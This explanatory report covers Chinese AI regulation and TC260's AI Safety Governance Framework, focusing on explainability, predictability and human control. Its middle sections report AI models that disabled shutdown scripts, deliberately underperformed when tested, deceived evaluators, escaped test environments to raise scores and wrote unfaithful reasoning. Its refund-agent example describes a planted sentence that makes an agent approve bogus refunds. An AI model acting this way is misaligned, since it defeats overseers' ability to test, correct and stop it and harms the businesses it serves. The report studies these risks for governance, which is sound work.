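# Chinese national AI safety frameworks and their rules on transparency and automated decisions

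## The Chinese rules and the bodies that issue them

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information; narrower regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots; technical standards; and voluntary guidance. It has no general AI law. The broadest guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework ("the Framework"), a national catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026.

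Several of these texts deal with automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that a computer program makes by analysing personal data. For example, a lender's software might turn down an application, or a shopping platform might set a price for one customer. A human may be involved, but if no human has a meaningful role, the decision is solely automated.

The texts all use much the same vocabulary, which makes them easy to misread. A call for "explainable" systems may be either a legal duty backed by fines or advice from a standards committee. Readers have to check who issued the text to tell which it is.

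### From law to guidance

The highest rules below the constitution are laws passed by the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, or by its Standing Committee. The full NPC meets once a year. The Standing Committee meets about every two months and passes most laws, which the president then promulgates. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) describes a typical round, in which the Standing Committee adopted several laws on 6 November 2026 and Xi Jinping signed the orders promulgating them. Laws bind everyone in the country, including state bodies. A breach can lead to fines, suspension of business, a civil suit or, where the criminal law also covers the act, prosecution. For AI, the University of Hong Kong's note *China AI Governance Triangle* (2025) lists the core laws as the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information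 Protection Law (PIPL), which contains the general rule on automated decisions.

The State Council, China's cabinet, adds detail to the laws through administrative regulations, which are also binding. More than 600 are in force, according to Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, in Huanqiu's press conference report *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. The State Council also proposes much of what the legislature later passes. According to Wu, the council sent 60 bills to the Standing Committee during the last five-year plan.

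Most AI-specific rules are departmental rules, which rank one level lower and are issued by ministries and agencies. Their titles usually contain the word "provisions" or "measures", and English writers often call them regulations. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads on most of them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes it as the primary regulator of internet content, cybersecurity and algorithms. The CAC also runs the register in which certain online services must file their algorithms and, under a second name, is the office of the Communist Party's commission on cyberspace. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which handles industrial policy for the technology sector and regulates telecoms companies, often co-signs the CAC's rules.

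A single set of rules can have many signatories. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study of how China balanced regulation and innovation in its rules on generative AI, compares the draft rules with the final measures. The CAC published the draft alone in April 2023, and it strongly favored control. Seven bodies issued the final measures that July, with content that did much more to accommodate innovation. The new signatories included the state planning commission and the science ministry, which may partly explain the shift.

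Departmental rules bind the companies within their scope, but ministries are limited in what they can impose. Under the Legislation Law, a ministry cannot add to people's duties or cut their rights without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. The State Council has also capped the fines that a ministry can create on its own authority, normally at 100,000 yuan, whereas PIPL allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's turnover in the previous year. Drafters avoid the cap by relying on the penalties in existing laws. Under the generative AI measures, regulators first apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, PIPL and other statutes. If those contain no penalty, regulators issue warnings, public criticism and orders to correct, and suspend the service if the company refuses to comply or the breach is serious.

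Chinese national technical standards are either mandatory (prefix GB) or recommended (prefix GB/T). The State Council issues or authorises mandatory standards, and under the Standardization Law nobody may make, import, sell or provide a product or service that fails them. The national standardization authority issues recommended standards, which companies may choose not to follow. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) does most of the drafting for AI security. It works under the CAC's guidance and draws its members from government, universities and industry.

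The MIIT also plays a large part in setting standards. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that MIIT vice-minister Xin Guobin put the number of "key standards" for AI at nearly 200 in August 2026. That figure includes all kinds of standards, and the great majority of Chinese national standards are recommended rather than mandatory. The MIIT, the Party's cyberspace office and other bodies also issued a plan for which AI standards China should write. The plan, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University), covers standards for the technology itself and for its use in particular industries.

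A recommended standard can still have practical force if a law or departmental rule refers to it, a customer writes it into a contract, or a regulator uses it as a benchmark in a review. A company that publicly declares that it meets a standard but does not is liable to its customers.

The Framework ranks below all of this. TC260 issues it as guidance, which has less status than even a GB/T standard, and companies are not required to follow it. They still have a reason to read it, because TC260 also drafts the AI security standards, and a risk described in the Framework can later appear in a standard.

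The Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, is outside this hierarchy. Its judicial interpretations bind the lower courts and settle how judges apply a law. It also issues policy "opinions" to the courts, including one on their own use of AI.

### The main instruments, 2021 to 2026

| In force or published | Instrument | Subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2021 | Data Security Law | Duties of anyone who handles data, graded by the data's importance | Binding law |
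| 1 November 2021 | PIPL | Personal data, including automated decisions | Binding law |
| 1 March 2022 | Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | Ranking, recommendation and similar algorithms online; algorithm filing | Binding departmental rule |
| December 2022 | Supreme People's Court opinions on AI | Use of AI in the courts | Judicial policy for courts |
| 10 January 2023 | Provisions on deep synthesis | Deepfakes and other synthetic media | Binding departmental rule |
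| 15 August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | Generative AI services for the public in China | Binding departmental rule |
| 9 September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | AI risks and countermeasures | Voluntary guidance |
| 1 January 2025 | Network data security regulations | Detailed duties under the three core laws | Binding State Council regulation |
| 1 September 2025 | Labelling measures, with standard GB 45438-2025 | Marks on AI-generated content | Binding departmental rule and mandatory standard |
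| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Revised list of risks and countermeasures | Voluntary guidance |
| 1 November 2025 | GB/T 45654-2025 | Security requirements for generative AI services | Recommended standard |
| 1 January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Network security; first article on AI | Binding law |
| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Current version | Voluntary guidance |

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

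The Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016 but contained nothing on AI until the Standing Committee amended it on 28 October 2025. The 14-article amendment also raises fines and extends the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). The first draft, which went to legislators in September 2025, had no AI provision, according to Caixin Global (2025).

Under the new Article 20, the state will support "fundamental research in artificial intelligence", as translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, and work on key technologies such as algorithms. The article also covers training data and computing power and, according to China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025), provides for better ethics rules and stronger risk monitoring. It also supports the use of AI in cybersecurity work, which CSET's *Cybersecurity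 Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a translation of the whole amended law, identifies as one of the most notable changes.

Article 20 is binding law, but each clause describes what the state will do. It puts no duty on a developer or a bank and gives no right to a person whom a program has turned down. Kurtz and Krawiecka overstate the amendment when they say it adds "dedicated AI compliance provisions", since a company can't comply with or breach a promise that the government will fund research. The article's practical use is probably indirect. Ministries need a basis in higher law before they can impose duties, and they can now cite Article 20 for rules on AI ethics or risk monitoring.

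### The comprehensive AI law that does not yet exist

Article 20 can be read as a stand-in for a larger law that was not ready. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the Standing Committee. Caixin Global reports that the 2025 plan dropped it and referred only to legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the unofficial drafts, disputes that the project stalled. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI, summarises two of her essays. According to that summary, she thinks the new wording marks a shift towards changing the whole legal system, with AI clauses added to laws that are already up for revision. Her example is the Road Traffic Safety Law, which needs provisions on driver assistance. Events since then fit her account fairly well. The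 Cybersecurity Law got its AI article, and the NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), schedules the Road Traffic Safety Law for a first reading.

AI legislation itself ranks much lower in that plan. The Standing Committee scheduled 15 bills for further debate and 19 for a first reading, and none of them is a general AI law. AI appears only in the preparatory tier, where one sentence lists it with online abuse, taxation and support for agriculture. The responsible bodies are expected to research and draft legislation in these fields, and the legislators will take up a bill if circumstances allow. The State Council goes further in its own plan for 2026, promising to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation and improve the law on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026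 agenda* (2026).

Officials have grown more definite about an AI law over the year. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that in March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation. By 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, was talking about speeding up the passage of "the AI law", according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*.

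The fullest statement came on 3 November 2026 from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the government will speed up work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, drawing on its experience so far to write the general law. It will also speed up legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of an AI system. At the same briefing, Wang cited several AI safety incidents around the world that year and called for countries to develop safety standards together, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026).

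Wang gave no date in either report, and Caixin states that China has no national AI law so far. A day later, in China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026), senior prosecutor Liu Taizong still spoke of "the AI law" as something that prosecutors would help to develop. The Standing Committee session that closed on 6 November passed no AI law. It did ratify an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but the agreement does not change the duties of Chinese companies.

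Scholars have meanwhile written several versions of the missing law:

- A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).
- Another group followed in March 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) summarises a text that covers public and private uses, gives special attention to "critical AI" and includes penalties.
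- A later update of an expert draft added protection for whistleblowers and widened the scope of ethics reviews, according to AI Safety in China.
- Zhejiang University's version appeared in October 2026.

None of these drafts has legal force, and they carry less authority than the Framework because no state body issued them. They are useful mainly as a guide to what Chinese lawyers argue about. The journal's editors, introducing the essays in *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), observed that most scholars had come to support faster legislation but still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

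### Four terms and a refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan and the bank's program refuses her.

Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system to a particular audience. A bank might tell applicants that a program scores them, give a regulator the list of data the program uses, and publish nothing. The system is then transparent to the regulator, partly transparent to applicants, and opaque to the public.

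Explainability is the degree to which someone can accurately tell people how the system reached its output. An explanation can cover the system in general or a single decision. Before the woman applied, the bank could have given a general explanation that the program looks at income, repayment record and existing debts, and approves anyone who scores 60 points or more. That explanation is the same for every applicant, so it doesn't tell her why she was refused. To explain her refusal, the bank has to use her data. Say she got 30 points for income, 20 for her repayment record and only 4 for her debts, for a total of 54. The bank can then tell her that she fell 6 points short and that lower debts could have closed the gap.

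With a scorecard like this one, the second explanation takes a minute of arithmetic. A large neural network may have no points to read off. Engineers then estimate which facts most affected the decision, and the estimate can be wrong even when it sounds convincing. Chinese officials call this problem the "algorithm black box", a phrase Liu also used in his November speech.

Predictability is how well people can foresee a system's behaviour. The bank's staff might know from thousands of test cases that a neural network treats applicants with the same finances alike and does not change its answer when someone moves house, even if they can't explain its individual refusals. The scorecard is fully explainable, yet it could surprise everyone the first time an applicant has income from a source its designers never considered.

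Human oversight means arrangements that let people monitor, correct, override or stop the system. A loan officer who reads the applicant's file and can reverse the refusal provides it. If the officer instead clicks "confirm" on several hundred refusals a day, without the time to read them or the authority to change them, each refusal is a solely automated decision even though a person's name is on the letter.

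## Explainability and predictability in the AI Safety Governance Framework

When TC260 published the Framework in September 2024, the first risk it listed was that nobody can explain how a neural network reached its answer. After two revisions, the entry is still there in nearly the same words. TC260 originally advised developers to keep making their systems more explainable and predictable. The advice is voluntary, and it is hard to follow because researchers still can't trace how a large neural network reaches most of its outputs.

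### How the Framework is built

In the Framework, TC260 sorts the risks of AI into categories and sets out technical measures to address them. It then adds governance measures, meaning the rules, testing schemes, training and cooperation that governments, companies and industry bodies should establish. The Framework ends with guidelines for the people who develop, run and use AI systems. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice from 新华网, calls the sequence of risk classification, technical response and comprehensive governance the "core logic" that version 3.0 keeps from its predecessors.

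The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the AI Safety Governance Framework lists opaque algorithms as a risk alongside hacking, badly labelled training data and foreign export controls on chips.

| Version | Risk categories | Main additions | How TC260 arranges the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (9 September 2024) | Inherent; application | First catalogue of risks and countermeasures | By reader: developers, service providers, users in key areas, general users |
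| 2.0 (15 September 2025) | Inherent; application; derivative | Five risk levels; principles for trustworthy AI | By stage in the life of a system |
| 3.0 (14 September 2026) | Inherent; application; derivative | Separate headings for AI agents and for robots | By stage: development, deployment, operation, use |

Inherent risks come from the technology itself. Application risks come from the way people use it, and derivative risks are its wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. (TC260's English contents page for version 3.0 translates the Chinese word for the last group as "secondary" in one place and "derivative" in another.)

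TC260 issued version 3.0 of the framework after drafting it with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technical support centre, research institutes and companies, so the regulator was close to the drafting. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) loosely credits "the Chinese government" with issuing it.

In a state television interview (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave two reasons for companies to follow this voluntary guidance. Regulators can measure a company against the Framework when they supervise it, and customers may trust a company more if it follows the guidance. The first reason is stronger, because a company under investigation for breaking a binding rule would rather show that it followed the national guidance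 than explain why it didn't.

### Version 1.0: structure, reasoning and outputs

In its entry on explainability, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) describes inference in algorithms "represented by deep learning", the method behind modern neural networks, as a "black-box or grey-box" process. According to the framework, this means people can't predict the outputs or trace where they came from. When something goes wrong, they also can't quickly fix it or establish who was responsible.

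TC260 treated explainability as an engineer or accident investigator would, as a way to find faults and assign responsibility. The entry doesn't mention people affected by automated decisions, such as someone refused a bank loan, or give them a claim to an explanation. Their rights come from PIPL, which is binding.

The matching countermeasure, a single sentence, is that developers should constantly improve explainability and predictability so that they can clearly explain a system's internal structure, reasoning logic, technical interfaces and outputs. The explanation should accurately reflect "the process by which AI systems produce outcomes".

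The last condition, which researchers call faithfulness, is the hardest to meet. It requires an explanation to report what the system actually did. A plausible explanation can satisfy the listener without doing this. If the bank's network turned the woman down because of her postcode but the bank tells her it was because of her debts, she may well believe it, particularly if her debts are high.

TC260 handled transparency in a separate measure. Developers and providers should "properly disclose" the principles, capacities, uses and safety risks of their products, and label outputs clearly. The measure does not specify an audience, so a company could follow it by publishing a web page, briefing a regulator or adding a paragraph to a customer's contract. The guidelines for service providers are a little more specific and advise them to make public what a product can do, its limits and its intended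 users.

Some of the governance measures TC260 proposed in 2024 also bear on explainability and predictability. They include registering AI systems that are above a certain level of computing power or in specific industries, testing systems according to their risk, issuing digital certificates for AI systems that serve the public, and setting rules on visible and hidden labels for AI-generated content. Besides asking developers for clear explanations, TC260 called for research into the transparency and explainability of AI decisions, drawing on machine learning theory, training methods and human-computer interaction.

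Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a governance "toolbox" whose main value was to prepare for more detailed rules. The explainability provisions fit this description well because they identify a problem and the kind of remedy TC260 wants, but leave nearly all the detail to others.

### Version 2.0: levels, stages and principles

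The 2025 revision kept the overall structure and added detail, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards. The biggest change was a method for grading risks, since version 1.0 had only the general idea of grading AI systems. The method has five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed.

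Grading AI applications could make demands for explanation more reasonable by letting standard-writers match them to each application's effects. Few people need to know why a program suggested a film, and a company would waste money documenting each suggestion. A program that scores loan applicants for a national bank affects more people, and a mistake does each of them more harm. When SESEC wrote its summary, TC260 had begun recruiting experts for a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications.

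Version 2.0 also reorganized the guidelines, which version 1.0 had grouped by type of reader, to follow a system from development through deployment to daily operation and use. This matters for explainability because some records can only be made at the time. A developer that doesn't record the sources of its training data while collecting it won't be able to reconstruct the full list after a complaint. Nor will it be able to recover the version of a model that made a particular decision if an update has overwritten it.

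Wen also dates the principles for trustworthy AI to this version. In version 3.0 they are Appendix 3, which takes up about two pages at the back of the Chinese text, after a much longer appendix on agents.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called version 2.0 a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. The Framework is probably better evidence of what worries the people who write Chinese standards than of what Chinese companies do.

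### Version 3.0: opaque algorithms, closed models and surprises

The explainability entry in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is titled "insufficient explainability". In translation, it states that deep-learning algorithms run on complex logic and reason opaquely, so their outputs may be hard to predict or to attribute to a cause. Anomalies, failures and errors may be hard to correct quickly and to trace to whoever is responsible. Compared with the 2024 version, the entry drops the "black-box or grey-box" label and expands "anomalies" into a longer list, but the substance is the same.

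The text around the explainability risk has changed more than the entry itself. In version 1.0, explainability came first in a single list of model and algorithm risks. TC260 has since split that list and put model risks ahead of algorithm risks. Two of the model risks concern what outsiders can know about a system and what anyone can predict about it.

One risk is unreliable safety mechanisms. The developer of a closed model keeps the trained weights private and alone designs the safety rules. TC260 objects that these rules are not transparent, that outsiders find them hard to audit or verify, and that users can't adjust them. It adds that the mechanisms distinguish poorly between situations. The audience for transparency, which includes auditors and customers, is clearer here than anywhere in version 1.0.

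Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights and most leading American ones don't, so the complaint falls mainly on foreign products. It is still fair, because an outsider who can only send questions to a model can't check how its safeguards work inside. Open models can be examined freely, both by auditors and by people who want to strip out their protections. TC260 notes in the same entry that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer can't update every copy once a flaw is found.

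The other risk is that models may behave unexpectedly. They may break rules to finish a task, acquire system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. In a boxed note, TC260 cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Other models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked real systems to raise their scores.

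The note names no company, but the last case closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that the agents seemed to act mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

These cases separate predictability from explainability, whereas in version 1.0, published in 2024, TC260 treated unpredictable outputs as a result of opaque algorithms. When a model games a test, its developers may understand afterwards exactly what it did and why, and still have failed to foresee it. TC260 itself concludes that such behaviour puts the validity of safety evaluations in doubt.

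The preface extends this concern to AI that improves itself and to whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. Xi Jinping voiced a related concern in a speech at the World AI Conference, using the same terms TC260 uses for its categories, inherent and derivative risks. DigiChina's *Forum* treats this wording as a possible sign of worry about unpredictable AI, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the international safety community's concerns about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend.

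TC260 addresses inherent risks like these with technical measures in part 3 of the document and advice to developers in part 5. Official commentary on the measures stresses traceability. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, describes a plan to build up testing, content identification and traceability while companies improve their internal management and emergency procedures, so that they can discover, locate and deal with problems. Companies should build safety into every step from a product's design to its retirement. The stated principles include an ecosystem of "safe, reliable, fair and transparent" research and use, a phrase that has barely changed since 2024.

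Traceability is easier to achieve than explainability. A company can locate a fault by finding which version of a model produced an output, what data the model received and which tool it called, without knowing why the model produced that output.

### What a developer can hand over

Suppose the bank buys its scoring model from a developer and asks for everything that would help it explain a refusal. The four items in TC260's 2024 countermeasure vary greatly in difficulty. Technical interfaces are easy to explain because engineers wrote them and can document them. Internal structure is easy to disclose, since the developer can state how many layers the network has and how they connect, and can even supply every weight. But a human reader can learn almost nothing from those billions of numbers, even though they fully determine the output. The model's outputs and reasoning are the hardest to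 explain.

**Documentation** covers what the developer built, what data it used, what the system is for and where it tends to fail. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the British data protection regulator (ICO), would class most of this as a process-based explanation, which concerns a system's design and governance, rather than an outcome-based explanation of a particular case. Documentation can't explain an individual refusal, and it can also be incomplete. TC260 lists developers who keep no record of their training data among the data risks in version 3.0.

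**Logs** record the input, the model version, the output and any tools the system used. They are accurate if nobody alters them, but they don't show how the model computed the output. They are most useful for rerunning a case. If the developer has kept the old model, the bank can resubmit the woman's application with one fact changed. If the model approves her when her debts are 20,000 yuan lower, the bank knows that this change affects her result, even if it doesn't understand how the network works. This kind of counterfactual test is the most useful explanation most companies could give today. Testers need to choose the changes carefully, because some make no sense on their own (a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment), and the result holds only for the changes they tried.

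Test results give evidence of how predictable a model is. Suppose the developer checks 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the address, and the model never changes its answer. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the test rules out failure rates above roughly 0.3% at 95% confidence. A bank with a million applications a year could still see up to 3,000 failures. To rule out more than 30, it would need about 100,000 pairs with no failures.

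The sum also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A scoring model that only outputs a number has little scope to behave differently in tests, but for the advanced general-purpose models in TC260's boxed note, the second assumption is the one most in doubt. Chinese testers have started to look for this problem directly. In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, added deception, loss of control and model self-awareness to its AI Safety Benchmark, according to AI Safety in China.

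**Feature attributions** divide responsibility for an output among the inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, from game theory. The analyst starts with a typical applicant, swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time, notes how much the output changes at each swap, and averages over every possible order. With two facts, income and savings, the value for income is:

½[v(income) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(savings)]

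Here *v* is the program's output (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) after swapping in the facts named in brackets. Suppose Program A approves anyone with good income or good savings, and Program B approves only people with both. The typical applicant has both. The woman has neither, so both programs refuse her.

For program A, swapping in only her income or only her savings leaves the approval in place, so the value for income is ½(1 − 1) + ½(0 − 1) = −½. For program B, either swap alone causes a refusal, so the value is ½(0 − 1) + ½(0 − 0) = −½. By symmetry, the value for savings is also −½ in both programs. The two explanations are calculated correctly, but they are identical, so she can't learn from them what she most needs to know, which is whether she could get the loan by improving either her income or her savings, as under program A, or would have to improve both, as under program B.

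Attributions can also be manipulated. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built programs that discriminated by race but made these two popular attribution methods point to harmless features instead. Both methods feed a program many altered inputs, which often look unlike real data. The programs detected these inputs and did not discriminate on them, while continuing to discriminate against real people. An auditor who relies on attributions therefore needs to control how they are made.

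**A model's stated reasoning** is the item on the list most easily mistaken for an explanation. Many language models write out their working before they answer, but the working can omit what caused the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the switch, so faithful working would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

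Both models date from early 2025, and current models may well have different rates. The written reasoning still had some value, since it revealed the hint in a good share of cases, and on harder problems a model may need to write down the steps that matter to reach the answer. But a bank that lets a language model assess applications and then copies its stated reasons into the refusal letter has no assurance that those were the actual reasons for the decision.

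**Evidence from inside the model** is the closest match to what TC260 asked for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations within Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model correctly added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which did not match the mechanism the researchers had traced. Their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each prompt took skilled people considerable effort.

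Progress since then has changed the field's aims. In "Interpretability team priorities update", Jack Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks fully and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proven difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary text has gone better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools on its products, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

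This is a problem for the 2024 countermeasure, because one of the best-equipped groups in the world, with full access to its own company's models, has put aside the goal of a full explanation for now, and a Chinese bank or its supplier can't be expected to do better. Regulators might eventually be able to use text translations of a model's internal activity, but people will have to check those translations for faithfulness too. Outside auditors also can't use most of these methods without access to a model's internals, which partly supports TC260's complaint about closed models.

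### The missing threshold

TC260 has not set a threshold for what counts as "explainable". A company can publish a diagram of its network and claim to have improved explainability, and a regulator can judge the same diagram inadequate, without either misreading the Framework. Wen's measure is of limited help here because it has no defined unit of measurement.

The committee has set numerical thresholds elsewhere. In February 2024 it published a technical document on the security of generative AI services, the forerunner of the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025. Under that document, testers put at least 1,000 questions to a model and should find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. The rules for what counts as acceptable are open to argument, but two testing firms could run the same procedure and compare results.

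Defenders of the Framework can answer that guidance is meant to identify a problem, while standards and regulations supply the numbers later. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly describes Chinese regulation as a flexible system that combines mandatory registration and testing of models with technical standards written by experts from industry, academia and government. On the defenders' view, setting a threshold early would do harm by locking in a measure that researchers may discard in a year.

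The history of labelling supports them. Version 1.0 called for rules on explicit and implicit labels for AI-generated content, and within a year China had a binding regulation and a mandatory standard on such labels. But the CAC published its draft labelling rules only five days after version 1.0 came out, so they were evidently well under way by then. The Framework was a reliable guide to the coming rules more than a cause of them.

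Work on explainability has moved more slowly. In May 2026, TC260 published a practice guideline on ethics and safety in AI applications, which covers topics including automated decision-making and algorithm governance. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) describes it as a "principle-based reference" for companies, regulators and testing institutions, so it is also voluntary, and the Framework already contained principles. According to AI Safety in China, an updated plan of AI safety standards was still pending early that year.

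Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC centre that helped to draft version 3.0, told state television that compliance testing needs improvement, according to 央广网. He wanted regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails, but his examples did not include explainability. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the drafting bodies, described an evaluation system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Such a system could work well for explanations, but companies, third parties and regulators would all need to know what to check for.

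Many specialists have similar doubts. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) warns that safety testing is becoming harder and that industry needs an overall framework for action. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both system evaluation and verification that a system works as specified among the areas that still need research. Wang Yi, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that China's AI rules are scattered across different branches of law without a core purpose, which creates both gaps and duplicate regulation. She proposes a dedicated AI law built around trust. Such a law could settle who is owed an explanation, but it couldn't make a neural network's reasoning readable.

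The defenders are right about guidance in general, but their reply holds only for the parts of explainability that can be measured. An inspector can check whether a picture is labelled, but no comparable test shows whether an explanation of a large network's reasoning is faithful. A standards committee that wrote a threshold today would therefore end up measuring something else, most likely how thorough or convincing the explanation looks, and would reward companies for writing well.

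Much of the rest could be standardized now. Europe already has a technical specification on the subject, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025). A Chinese counterpart could require lenders to keep each version of a model for as long as customers can complain about its decisions, log every input, and rerun a refused application with specified changes on request. It could also set the number of paired tests to run before launch, with more tests for higher risk levels. An inspector could verify compliance with each requirement without understanding the network.

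## Human control over models, applications and agents

A company that can't explain a system or predict everything it might do can still limit what it can do and keep a way to stop it. Chinese officials call this keeping AI under human control, a phrase they use for two aims. The first is to prevent people from losing control of very capable AI altogether. TC260 makes this one of the Framework's five principles and lists AI that escapes human control among the derivative risks. The second is to ensure that a person makes the final decision in particular cases, such as whether a customer gets a refund.

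Having people approve an application's decisions does little to keep the underlying model under human control. For example, a clerk who approves every refund has no influence over whether a model hides its abilities from its testers. TC260 proposes a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response for the larger danger of losing control of a model, but most of the detailed Chinese rules concern human control over applications' decisions.

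### Grading a refund agent

The Framework's five-level method grades systems by scenario, intelligence and scale, and a system's grade determines how much control it needs. SESEC translates the grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Wen explained in China Daily that the level of the specific risks should determine the level of the safety measures.

The grades are voluntary guidance. The Carnegie Endowment describes the method as a rubric that regulators should adapt to their own sectors, so a banking regulator and an e-commerce regulator could grade the same software differently.

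Suppose an online shop handles refunds with an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks by using tools, with limited human direction. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether to grant the refund, and instructs the payment system. It receives 20,000 requests a day, averaging 100 yuan each. At first an employee confirms every refund before it is paid. Later the shop removes this step, and the agent issues refunds on its own.

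The scale and the scenario are the same in both versions, and the scenario points to a low grade because the sums are small and nobody's health is at stake. Only the level of intelligence could differ, and only if the regulator takes it to include how much the system does unaided. That is the sensible reading, because the shop uses the same model in both versions and a grade based on the model's ability alone would not reflect the difference. The first version might then count as low risk and the second as moderate. If a payment company offered the second version to every shop in the country, the larger scale could raise its grade to considerable. Another regulator might reasonably grade each version one level higher.

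The employee matters because an agent can repeat one mistake thousands of times. Suppose someone posts a sentence online that makes the agent approve any refund request, and every request starts to include it. At the usual rate of about 14 requests a minute, a shop that takes six hours to notice will pay about 5,000 bogus refunds, or 500,000 yuan. An employee who saw the same odd sentence in ten messages in a row would probably raise the alarm within minutes.

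The person who confirms refunds needs time to read the messages. At 30 seconds per request, 20,000 requests take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. If five people work one shift each, they have about seven seconds per request. A human still formally confirms every refund, but the shop has done little to justify the lower grade.

### Limits on what an agent can do

TC260 puts agents first among the application risks in version 3.0 and devotes a nine-page appendix to managing them. The main text divides the risks into four groups: misuse of identity and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. In a note on autonomous cyberattacks, TC260 explains that these risks are more serious in an agent than in a chatbot because a flaw in reasoning can turn directly into a real action once an agent can use a network, run programs and change files.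 The guidance is not binding, but a company can use it to work out which controls an agent needs.

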